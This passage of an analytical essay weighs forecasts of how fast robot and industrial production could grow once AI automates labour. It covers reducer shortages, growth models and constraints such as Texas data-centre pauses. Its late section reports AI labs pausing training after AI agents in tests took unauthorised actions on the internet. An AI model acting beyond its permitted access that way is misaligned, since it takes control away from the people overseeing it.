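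Western companies could save time by converting car plants. Ford took eight to ten months to switch its Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles, and Denain and Rivière give six to ten months for a full refit in the United States. Conversion is less of an advantage in China, where a new factory can be ready just as soon. Chinese manufacturers already accounted for more than 97 per cent of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode.

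To estimate how much factory space the robots would take, Denain and Rivière start with RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory owned by the American company Agility. It makes between 150 and 500 robots a year and has a target of 10,000. They assume it will reach 60 per cent of that target, or 6,000 a year, which is about 0.09 robots per square foot. At that density, ten million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants on the scale of Tesla's in Texas. The estimate relies heavily on Agility's plans, since RoboFab now makes at most a twelfth of the output they assume, but car factories make about 0.1 cars per square foot, which makes it more believable.

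Denain and Rivière estimate that about 40,000 people could build these plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The second estimate may be low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and with as many workers per square foot, the 20 plants would need nearly 800,000, though larger plants should need fewer people per robot. Most of the jobs don't require advanced skills, so companies could train workers during construction. If AI can guide former office workers through repairs such as changing a pump, it could presumably guide them through assembling robots too.

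Labour and floor space therefore look manageable even at ten million robots a year. The main problem is the initial delay, after demand has jumped but before the new plants open.

### The gearbox shortage

Denain and Rivière compared the world's yearly production of each major robot component with the number that go into a robot. Manufacturers already make most components in very large quantities. They produce about seven billion cameras a year, for example, so a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 per cent of them. The supply of servo motors would become a problem at about 4.5 million humanoids a year, and the supply of torque sensors, which measure twisting force, at 1.25 million.

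The tightest limit on production comes from reducers, the gearboxes at a robot's joints. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer slows the rotation and increases the force, so a small motor can lift a heavy leg. A humanoid usually has 20 to 40 reducers, of three main types.

| Type of reducer | Typical joints | World production per year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
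|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Since each robot needs all three types, present supply would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year. That is about 31 times production in 2025, or five doublings. If production kept doubling every six months, it would reach that level in two and a half years, around the end of 2027. Counting from the third quarter of 2026, three doublings remain, which would take until early 2028 on the same trend, or until about August 2028 if each took eight months.

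The real limit is lower, because the calculation assumes every reducer in the world goes into a humanoid, but other machines use them too. Quadrupeds use four planetary reducers each, so the 81,000 built in 2025 used about a tenth of the supply.

Better hands would make the shortage worse. Denain and Rivière base their figures on a fairly cheap humanoid without very dexterous hands. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied this design, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. If each robot needed 36 strain wave reducers instead of 12, there would be enough of them for only about 330,000 humanoids. Fingers also need much smaller reducers than other joints, and existing suppliers may not have the capacity to make them. Denain and Rivière point out that warehouses and light manufacturing don't need full dexterity, and that better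 software has often made up for simple grippers. But if Lee is right that poor hands keep robots out of most manual work, the robots that could cause a demand shock might be the ones that need the most reducers.

Companies can make more reducers. The parts must be accurate to within micrometres, which is difficult but far less demanding than making computer chips, and doesn't require a clean room. Chinese suppliers are investing heavily, accept lower profits than the established Japanese firms, and are often near their customers. Denain and Rivière expect production to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a shock, enough for perhaps 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. With a shock, they think it could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million.

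Some evidence suggests that Chinese manufacturers can move into robot parts quickly. Global Times' *China's hidden robotics engine* (2026) describes a maker of heated towel rails that now has an order for structural parts for a humanoid's joints, and a maker of vacuum-cleaner motors that has started to deliver motors for robot hands. Robot parts often bring in less than 1 per cent of such companies' sales, so the companies could presumably make many more if orders came. Global Times belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and has reason to present the industry favourably. The examples also mostly involve motors, sensors and structural parts, which were not the tightest limit on robot production.

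### Production by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine the two methods to estimate how many robots a year the world could make by the end of 2030 if the shock arrived at the end of 2027. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of full-speed growth in humanoid production. The estimate for humanoids is therefore lower than the 10 to 30 million based on past shocks alone.

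| Type of robot | Clearly achievable per year | Plausible per year | At or near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

More than 15 million humanoids a year would require unusually good luck, especially with reducers, and probably simple designs without dexterous hands.

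If production rose steadily from 200,000 a year to between 5 and 10 million, factories would have built roughly 4.5 to 7.5 million humanoids over the three years. Billions of people do physical work, so this would be far too few to replace them or change most people's jobs. But a robot that worked day and night would work about four times as many hours as a person on a 40-hour week. If the robots were also as fast as people and rarely broke down, the fleet could do the work of 18 to 30 million people, roughly in line with Cotra's guess at how many people keep today's AI systems running. The fleet might therefore be large enough to matter for self-sufficient AI, if its owners used it for that.

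Whether demand is nearly unlimited also depends on the price. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd estimates that a humanoid costs about $100,000 when factories make perhaps 10,000 a year. He expects this to follow an experience curve, in which unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Solar energy became about 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling, and estimates for other industries range from 5 to 40 per cent. At 20 per cent, ten doublings would bring the cost of a humanoid down to about $11,000, less than half a year's pay for an American labourer on $13 an hour. At 5 per cent, it would still be about $60,000. The steep fall in quadruped prices suggests that 5 per cent is too pessimistic, though a humanoid with good hands is a more complicated machine.

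### A million robots a month in AI 2027

Production grows much faster in *AI 2027*. In the race ending, the special economic zones are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In the slowdown ending, the February 2028 chapter projects a million a month by mid-2028. That rate, equal to 12 million a year, is above Denain and Rivière's plausible range for humanoids and comes at least two years earlier.

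The two forecasts cover different sets of machines. The total in the slowdown ending includes self-driving vehicles and assembly-line equipment as well as humanoids. On a loose enough definition, the world passed a million robots a month long ago, and it now makes about four million vacuum cleaners, other wheeled robots and drones a month. If a tenth of the robots in *AI 2027* were humanoids, factories would be making 1.2 million humanoids a year, which would still be a very fast start, though slightly less than Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable by the end of 2030.

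The starting dates explain almost none of the gap, because OpenBrain begins converting factories in February 2028, only about two months after Epoch's hypothetical shock. Factory space doesn't explain it either. Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that American plants build about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of them might yield 100,000 robots a month. Epoch's figures support this, since robot factories produce about as many robots per square foot as car factories produce cars.

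The conversion is much faster in *AI 2027*, however. The zones are running by May, three months after OpenBrain starts buying plants, while Denain and Rivière allow six to ten months to refit one American car plant. The supply of reducers is an even bigger problem. If the 100,000 robots a month were all humanoids of the kind Epoch describes, they would need 7.2 million planetary reducers a year, and the world now makes 3 million. A million humanoids a month would need 72 million a year.

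In *AI 2027*, superintelligent AI overcomes such obstacles by directing both workers and suppliers. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate in an appendix that this makes the conversion about five times as fast as in the Second World War.

A rough calculation shows the effect of that number. Increasing production from 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027 to 12 million a year, or a million a month, is a 60-fold rise. This would take about 2.7 years, until September 2030, at the wartime growth rate of American tank production, or four years at the rate for fighter planes. Dividing these times by five gives about seven to ten months, so production would reach a million a month between July and October 2028, which is between the dates in the two endings of *AI 2027*. The assumption about who runs the expansion can therefore account for nearly the whole gap, even if every robot is a humanoid.

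Kokotajlo and colleagues say they are very uncertain about the fivefold figure. Their main example is a claim by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time, which they take "with a massive grain of salt". A data centre is also easier to build quickly than a new robot industry, because much of the work is installing equipment that other companies have already made. An AI manager could put every spare reducer in the world to use, but making 24 times as many would first require building more gear-cutting machines.

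A commenter in the discussion *Once robots can do physical jobs* goes much further and guesses that factories would make a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. The commenter argues that physical bottlenecks can't be very severe, because SpaceX seems to have moved about five times as fast as Blue Origin. Superintelligent AI would also have many more minds than Musk's companies, all thinking faster. But one company can outpace another by hiring the best engineers and getting parts first from shared suppliers, which doesn't show that all the suppliers could speed up together. A billion humanoids of Epoch's design would need six billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times present production.

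Superintelligent AI would not have to use that design, though. It could put robots on wheels, which would remove the hip, knee and ankle joints and their reducers, or build simple machines for most jobs and use humanoids only in places with stairs. Epoch's component limits apply to the robots that people make now, so they are a weaker guide to an expansion in which AI also designs the robots. The time it takes to build and equip a factory would be harder to eliminate through design. If AI managers brought a plant into production in much less than the eight months that Tesla needed in Shanghai, that would be early evidence for the fivefold figure. They could attempt this well before superintelligence.

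## Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière assumed people would build all the robots. In an industrial explosion, robots would take over that work, and each new robot could help build more.

### How a supply chain copies itself

Building more humanoid robots requires more gearboxes for their joints, and so more machines to cut the gears. Those machines contain castings, bearings, motors and control chips. The castings require steel, which requires ore, electricity and a mill. Robots would have to dig the ore, drive it to the mill, and run and repair the mill. They would also have to build new mines, mills and power stations, because the existing ones would soon reach full capacity. If robots could do all of this, the whole system could double in size without any more people, even though no single robot could copy itself.

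Forethought expects many of the first robots in such a system to be humanoids, because most of today's equipment is designed for human workers. Later factories could use machines of whatever shape suits the job. The early robots might specialise in making more robots, because that would be their most valuable use.

This supply chain also includes the chemical plants that make plastic for robot casings. If no robot can replace the pumps in those plants, making robots with plastic casings still depends on human engineers.

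The loop could also speed up AI progress. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes robots that mine and transport the raw materials for chips, then build and run the chip factories. AI companies would use the extra chips to train better AI, which would design better robots, which would build more chip factories.

### Growth when factories can make workers

A company that builds a second factory today has to find people to staff it. In the standard formula used earlier to check Forethought's tenfold estimate, doubling the machines and buildings without adding labour raises output by only about 32 per cent. If robots do all the labour, however, workers are just another kind of machine. Doubling the machines then doubles output, and the formula reduces to

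Y = A × K

where Y is yearly output, K is the stock of machines and buildings, and A is the output from each dollar of that stock. Economists call this an AK model. The stock grows each year by

g = s × A − δ

where s is the share of output that owners reinvest and δ is the share of the stock that wears out.

Suppose each dollar of machinery produces 50 cents of output a year, and 8 per cent of the machinery wears out annually. If the owners reinvest everything, the stock grows by 42 per cent a year and doubles in about two years. If they reinvest a fifth, it grows by 2 per cent a year and doubles in about 35 years. Automated labour therefore makes very fast growth possible only if owners reinvest most of the output. Binder says people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have nobody to work in them.

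The economist Robin Hanson made this argument in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that factories can double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, while the number of workers grows much more slowly. If machines could replace almost all the workers, the economy might double every month or so. Hanson gave no calculation for that figure, and estimates of the doubling time that include mines, power stations and buildings are much longer.

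He also compares this change with earlier ones, saying that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 under farming, and every 15 under industry. Extrapolating from these and some earlier biological transitions, he expects another jump within roughly a century. Five transitions are very little evidence for a date, but the argument about factories doesn't depend on them.

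Hanson is sceptical of forecasts that start with an intelligence explosion. He argues that people can imagine thousands of feedback loops, but hardly any have ever changed the rate of growth. If an intelligence explosion needs machines at least as smart as people, he expects factory-made labour to come first, which reverses the order in most staged forecasts. He seems to assume that machines with human intelligence could also do factory work straight away. If AI can do research years before a robot can change a pump, the intelligence explosion could still start first.

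Economists' models predict fast growth only if AI can replace human labour. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 per cent. At 30 per cent a year, output would double in about 2.6 years. The paper gives about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century, but warns that this prediction applies growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has observed them to work.

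### Capital and output in American manufacturing

Forethought estimates the first robot doubling time in two ways. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI that can control robots as well as people control their bodies.

One method compares the value of factories and their equipment with the value they add each year, meaning sales minus the cost of materials and services from other firms. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (Forethought prints both figures as billions instead of trillions, which must be a mistake, because *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses statistics from the same agency and puts all private equipment and structures in the United States at about $27 trillion.) The ratio of capital to annual value added is 2.1, so if factories made only more factories and equipment, they would take about two years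 to match their existing capital.

Forethought then considers several adjustments to the two-year doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but it considers this a small problem because some companies have been much faster. Human labour accounts for very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, and robots would cost something too, but Forethought expects the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh this. Finally, it assumes that very capable AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to between six months and one year, which it summarises as "roughly 1 year or less".

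*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that running every plant around the clock, with realistic breaks for maintenance, would raise the economy's maximum growth rate by about 40 per cent. This adjustment seems reasonable. The cost of robots and computing would lower the rate by only about 7 per cent.

The adjustment for AI managers is harder to defend, and without it the estimate would stay near two years. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that an American plant at the 90th percentile produces roughly 50 per cent more than an average plant from the same inputs. It attributes only about a third of the spread between plants to factors that AI could plausibly replace, such as management and research. To double factories' output, AI would therefore have to do much more than raise every factory to the standard of today's best.

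The starting figure of two years also has problems. Much of manufacturing's value added comes from food, medicine and other consumer goods, and the factories that make them can't quickly switch to making machinery such as lathes. The method counts only the capital inside manufacturing, although new factories also require mines, power stations and construction equipment. Finally, some output only replaces worn-out machines. If 8 per cent of the capital wears out each year, replacing it takes $0.43 trillion of output and raises the doubling time to 2.5 years.

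The 2.5-year doubling time comes from dividing capital by yearly output, which ignores what new machines produce during the doubling. If every new machine started work immediately, compounding would cut the doubling time to about 1.7 years, though construction delays would cancel part of that gain.

### A humanoid that pays for itself

Forethought's other method starts with a single humanoid. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A humanoid working day and night could work three times as many hours and, if controlled by a good AI, might do twice as much per hour. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year, so if it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

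Forethought thinks five months is too short. The $100,000 includes only a small charge for the factory, because the owner spreads the cost of the building and equipment over many years of production. Once the robot industry outgrows existing factories, it must build new ones for each doubling. If owners normally recover the cost over ten years but the number of robots doubles every year, the charge for the factory rises tenfold.

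A simple equation shows how much this matters. Let T be the doubling time in years and f the factory's share of the original $100,000. A robot's earnings over one doubling, in thousands of dollars, must cover the cost of a new robot:

240T = 100(1 − f) + 100f × 10/T

T would be about two years if the factory charge were the whole cost, and about 15 months if it were 30 per cent. Forethought's range at this point is one to two years, so the adjustment seems about right.

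Forethought also accounts for the downsides of rushing construction. Factories usually take one or two years to build, and it thinks that a five-month doubling would require building them in weeks, about 50 times as fast. That requirement is probably too strict, because a factory built in two months would still have three months to make robots. However, two months is little more than a third of the 168 days it took to build Tesla's Shanghai plant.

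The estimate then drops again, to about a year or less, because Forethought supposes that human thinking might account for half the cost of making a robot and that AI would do this thinking almost for free. Forethought gives no evidence that the share is half.

A deeper problem is that the $40,000 wage reflects what a worker adds in an economy with plenty of machines and materials for each person. If robots multiplied faster than everything else, labour would become cheap and equipment scarce. A second robot in the pump bay might be useful, but a tenth would only get in the way. Binder calculates that a $30,000 humanoid replacing labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, yet he expects an automated economy to take about a year to double. Payback time helps a buyer decide whether to get a robot, but it is a poor guide to how fast mines and power stations can multiply.

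Forethought gives this method less weight than the comparison of capital with output. The main text says the first doubling might take "on the order of a year", but the appendix says "a few years, rather than months or decades". The longer estimate fits the evidence better. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and products in high demand, such as solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, have doubled about every two years.

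### An estimate for the whole economy

The calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts by Binder, includes the mines, power stations and builders that Forethought's first method leaves out. With only one industry, the calculation would be

g = (1 − a − w) / b

For each dollar of output, a is the amount spent on materials, w is the amount spent replacing worn-out equipment, and b is the value of the capital needed to produce it. Whatever remains after a and w can become new capital, so the industry can grow at a rate of g = (1 − a − w) / b. If a is 0.50, w is 0.05 and b is 0.70 (invented figures), then g is about 0.64 a year, and the industry doubles in about 13 months.

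Binder solves this for 398 American industries together. He uses government data on what each industry buys from the others to look for the mix that lets them all grow at the same, fastest possible rate. The table shows how the doubling time changes as he adds more realistic assumptions. I have converted most of his growth rates into doubling times.

| Assumptions, added one after another | Plants run as they do today | Plants run day and night |
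|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining becomes harder and other energy replaces fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| New buildings and equipment take time to start work | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

None of these figures depends on better technology. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for other rich countries, using less detailed data, and most of the results were between one and two years.

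Binder's figures are close to Forethought's, but the two estimates are not independent. Forethought thanks Binder for suggesting the comparison of capital with output, and Binder thanks Forethought's Tom Davidson for comments. Both estimates also use some of the same American statistics.

In the model's fast-growing economy, machinery accounts for 17 per cent of output, compared with 1 per cent today, and construction for almost 20 per cent, compared with 5. Robots account for only 1.4 per cent. Moving to this mix takes time because the present economy makes too few of the machines that make other machines. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses energy output as a rough measure of the economy's size. If owners reinvest half of all output and new capital takes six months to start work, energy output doubles 4.3 years after full automation and doubles again 2.3 years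 later.

Robots multiply much faster at first because there are so few of them. The model projects more than 20 million robots around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth, if plants run day and night. A one-year doubling time for robots could therefore be right for the early years while the economy as a whole takes more than four years to double.

Factories could also change their methods without inventing anything new. An automated plant needs no offices, canteens or driver's cabs. It could use cheap machines that wear out quickly, since a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. It could also return to older methods. A steel mill from 1947 employed more people than a modern one but used less equipment per tonne, which would be an advantage if robot labour were nearly free. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates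 that such changes would cut the doubling time to four to eight months, before allowing for consumption. Binder says that some of the effects are very uncertain, and he is most confident about removing the things that exist only for human workers.

### How quickly growth could accelerate

If robots and factories became easier to make, they would multiply faster. Forethought assumes that halving their cost doubles their growth rate. Suppose that costs halve after every n doublings, and that each of the first n doublings takes d years. Each of the next n then takes d/2 years, each of the following n takes d/4, and so on. The total time is

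nd + nd/2 + nd/4 + … = 2nd

The table shows the results if the first doubling takes one year.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost (n) | Time for the first ten doublings | Limit on the total time (2nd) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 2 years |
| 3 | 5.4 years | 6 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years | 10 years |

Ten doublings would multiply the number of robots by about a thousand and, without any acceleration, would take ten years. If d is two years instead of one, every figure in the table doubles.

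The formula must eventually fail, because it implies infinitely many robots after 2 × n × d years. With n equal to 1, the eleventh doubling would take less than nine hours.

Forethought bases n on the experience curves of various sectors.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
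| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 |

Forethought concludes from these figures that n is probably between 1 and 5. It treats chips as an outlier and notes that ARK Invest doesn't publish its raw data. The figures for chips, agriculture and the whole economy are based on doublings of research spending instead of production, so applying them to robots means assuming that robot research doubles each time the number of robots does.

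Several of the ranges extend to 10, well above Forethought's upper figure. Todd cites estimates that costs fall by 5 to 40 per cent with each doubling, which imply values of n from about 1.4 to 13.5. If n were 13.5, the limit would be 27 years. AI engineers might learn more from each doubling than people did, which would make n smaller, but past experience curves can't show by how much.

The curve for robots may also be the wrong one to use. In Binder's model, with plants running day and night, making both robots and computing free raises the growth rate by only about 8 per cent. Growth depends far more on buildings, machinery and power stations, so n should reflect how quickly those get cheaper. Forethought accepts that any type of capital with a less favourable curve could hold back the rest.

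### Construction delays and scarce inputs

Cheaper machines don't help much if they still take a long time to build. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a simple model with a fixed construction delay gives

g = A × e^(−gτ)

where A is the growth rate without a delay, τ is the delay in years, and e is about 2.718. Suppose the economy would double in 12 months without a delay. A six-month delay raises this to nearly 16 months. If machines then become eight times as productive, the doubling time would be six or seven weeks without the delay, but it is about four months with it. The formula for 2nd years ignores this, so it becomes less reliable as growth speeds up.

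Some delays would shrink if robot crews worked through the night and owners designed smaller, simpler plants. But concrete takes time to set, and a new chip factory needs a long period of adjustment before most of its chips work. Progress would have to shorten these steps as well as make each plant cheaper.

Scarce inputs can even make costs rise as production grows. Copper miners now dig ore that contains about 0.5 per cent copper. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that in an economy five times as large, new mines would have to use ore with half as much copper and would need about twice the equipment per tonne of metal. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, with somewhat larger motors and cables, so copper scarcity would slow growth only slightly. Energy is a larger constraint, because replacing fossil fuels with solar power and batteries, or with nuclear power, would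 lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 17 or 18 at the paper's projected 2030 costs.

Forethought points out that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people used materials more efficiently, found substitutes or improved mining. But an industrial explosion would produce in a few years the growth that used to take decades, so miners and engineers would have much less time to adapt. AI might help them adapt faster.

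### Very small machines

Forethought's last stage, nanotechnology, relies on small machines working faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface area relative to their volume. A cube shrunk to a tenth of its width has ten times as much surface area per gram, so it can absorb materials faster relative to its mass.

Machines wouldn't have to be microscopic to benefit from being smaller. In the discussion below the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an engineer estimates how quickly a machine shop could copy itself. Making everything five times smaller was the largest single improvement, and it helped cut the doubling time to about five weeks. The small shops would multiply first and build full-sized machines later. He admits that ovens, heat diffusion and electric motors don't get faster in the same way.

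Forethought uses biology to estimate how fast robot populations could ultimately double. Some bacteria double within hours, but they may be too simple to build complicated machines. Fruit flies have brains and senses, and at 29°C they grow from egg to adult in seven days. A female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a pair could become 202 adults in eight days, an average doubling time of a little over a day. Rats, a more cautious comparison, double in about six weeks in good conditions. Forethought therefore suggests a lower limit of days or weeks for robot doubling times.

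The flies do show that something complicated, able to sense and move, can copy itself in days out of common elements. But they live on sugar and protein made by other organisms, and biologists provide their warmth and shelter. Machines in an industrial explosion would have to produce everything they used, and much of it, such as steel and computer chips, is unlike anything a fly can make. Forethought recognises part of this problem, which is that a fly can't follow arbitrary instructions, so the machines would need some way to stop copying themselves and start building other things.

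The analogy doesn't set a firm limit on how fast robots could multiply either. Evolution favours organisms that survive predators, disease and winter, and these aren't necessarily the ones that double fastest, so engineers might build robots that double faster than organisms do.

Energy also sets a rough limit on how fast the economy could grow. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as their production uses, so an economy powered only by such panels couldn't double in weeks. Much thinner panels, built to last a year instead of 25, would make up the energy used to produce them sooner.

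Forethought also checks whether experience curves could bring doubling times down to days or weeks before the Earth ran out of room. It supposes that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids at 100 watts each, a billion times the 100,000 built so far. Extrapolating the curves over that billionfold increase cuts the doubling time from a year to a few days in the cautious case, a few hours in the middle case, and less than a second in the most aggressive one. The last result is impossible, which suggests the extrapolation covers too large a range.

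Starting from 100,000 humanoids overstates the room for growth, because the supply chain behind them already exists. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. Five per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth is about 500 times as much, which leaves room for only nine doublings of the industrial base. If the growth rate doubles after every three of these doublings, a one-year doubling time falls to about six weeks. If it doubles after every five, the doubling time falls only to between three and four months. Doubling times of weeks are therefore still possible on Forethought's assumptions, but experience curves alone don't shorten them to days unless costs fall unusually fast.

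### Chips, customers and the last manual tasks

A small industry can hold back a large one. In the discussion of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one participant thinks that doubling production of the most advanced chips could be the main obstacle to doubling everything else. Binder replies that chips make up little of the capital in his model, and that the industry could build extra capacity to make up for long delivery times. He also admits that his data could hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. That is a serious gap, because an average for all chipmaking is a poor guide to how fast a few suppliers could produce the most complicated machines. Another participant suggests that factories could expand production of older types of chip much more easily. Those might be good enough to control a robot's joints, but probably not to run the most capable AI.

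In the same discussion, somebody asks who would buy all the output, since nobody wants a new car every other day. The first few doublings don't face this problem. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. After that, demand might come from governments or companies competing for power. If two countries start out equal and their economies can grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will produce about twice as much after two years. The questioner regards arms races as special cases, not the normal course of an economy. That is fair, and it means the later doublings depend more on politics than the earlier ones.

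The argument also assumes that machines can do every essential job. Binder calculated 20-fold growth for an economy where people still do one task in 20. That is only a little over four doublings, well short of what the formula for acceleration describes. He expects AI to have automated the remaining tasks by then. But if one of them needs a hand as good as the pump engineer's, or knowledge that nobody has written down, it could be much harder to automate than the other 19.

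An Effective Altruism Forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was. Binder partly agrees in his own series, where he describes the usual prediction of slow growth as an implicit prediction that full automation won't happen, and accepts that this prediction may be right.

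## What slows use in the real world

Even if machines could do every job in Binder's model, people would still have to supply them with power, approve them, pay for them and keep them running. Some of these tasks already cause delays in the digital stage.

### Electricity, chips and memory

An AI company that wants more computing power needs advanced chips, memory to supply them with data, and a building with enough electricity. The scarcest of these sets the limit, so a company with chips for ten data centres but electricity for six can run only six.

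AI companies already strain TSMC's capacity to make chips, as Cotra said. Their chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked so that data can move in and out quickly. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already bought its entire output for 2026. New memory factories take years to build and equip, so high prices don't end a shortage quickly.

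In Texas, electricity became a political problem as well as a technical one. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres that wanted to connect to the state's grid, as Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*. According to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the grid operator, ERCOT, paused its first group study of large power users the same day. It also stopped giving data centres that draw 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres.

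Only the permit pause has clearly ended. The regulator was issuing permits again by 16 November, including one for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. But as of 28 November, The National Law Review had found no sign that ERCOT was approving grid connections again. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and state commissioners plan to discuss them a week later.

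The pause affects fewer projects than some headlines suggest. Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* counts every request in ERCOT's queue. Those requests total 474 gigawatts, more than five times Texas's record demand, and the chair of the state's utility commission said in June that much of that demand would never arrive. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centres faced possible delays. In September, ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects in its top tier. These would use 66.4 gigawatts, nearly three-quarters of the state's record demand, so power would be hard to find even without a pause.

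Some developers are building their own power stations, often with gas turbines, to rely less on the grid, but this doesn't satisfy people who object to the data centres themselves. Tom's Hardware reports that New York has banned projects larger than 50 megawatts for a year, and that Amazon dropped plans for four data centres in Northern Virginia after a public outcry. Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January and has promised an immediate moratorium.

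A shortage of data centres would slow AI research but might not stop it, because researchers can find ways to get more from the chips they have. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander attributes about half of AI scaling since 2020 to better algorithms. But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. In AI 2027, a fictional company has 300,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, yet algorithmic progress speeds up only about 50-fold because the company can't run enough experiments.

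### Paused training and delayed releases

AI companies also slowed their own work in 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic and OpenAI had temporarily halted some reinforcement learning after AI agents in tests took unauthorised actions on the internet. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and held back a planned release, GPT-6.1 Astra.

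OpenAI resumed that training on 1 October, after tightening security and cutting off the models' internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause therefore lasted less than a month. On 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

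Anthropic announced a separate delay on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

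Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build more capable successors. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company has also suspended public releases of new frontier models, though Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes this as a hold on only some newer models.

Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also released two models on 9 November, so customers might not have noticed a delay. But the blogger believes the company did delay something, because it mentioned the postponement in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

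These delays are short compared with the years that most staged forecasts put between digital and physical automation. A fixed waiting period would matter more if AI research sped up. A 14-day wait would be about 15 per cent of the cycle if a company finished a new frontier model every three months, and nearly half if it finished one every month. Older models could keep working during the wait. Amodei has recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would make a monthly cycle impossible if each model had to help build the next.

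### Capability and adoption

About 18 per cent of American firms used AI in November 2025, and 22 per cent did in July 2026, according to the US Census Bureau's business survey. At that rate, the share would take more than four and a half years to reach half. The survey counts firms rather than tasks, so a bakery that uses a chatbot to write adverts counts as much as a bank that uses one in every department.

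Test results have risen much faster, but they depend heavily on the test. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes a benchmark of office tasks that take professionals seven hours on average. On a subset of these, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as equal to or better than a person's 83 per cent of the time. That same month, the best system tested on freelance projects that take people several days completed only about 4 per cent of them to a human standard. Newer models may do much better, but in early 2026 firms had reasons besides inertia to keep people in those jobs.

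Reliability affects how much time AI saves a firm. Tawil notes that if a model is right 99 per cent of the time, somebody may still have to check all of its work, because nobody knows in advance which 1 per cent is wrong. Suppose the pump engineer takes four hours to write a maintenance plan, and AI can draft one in a minute. If she then spends an hour checking that the plan lists the right valves to close, she saves almost three hours, but the plant still needs someone who knows which valves those are.

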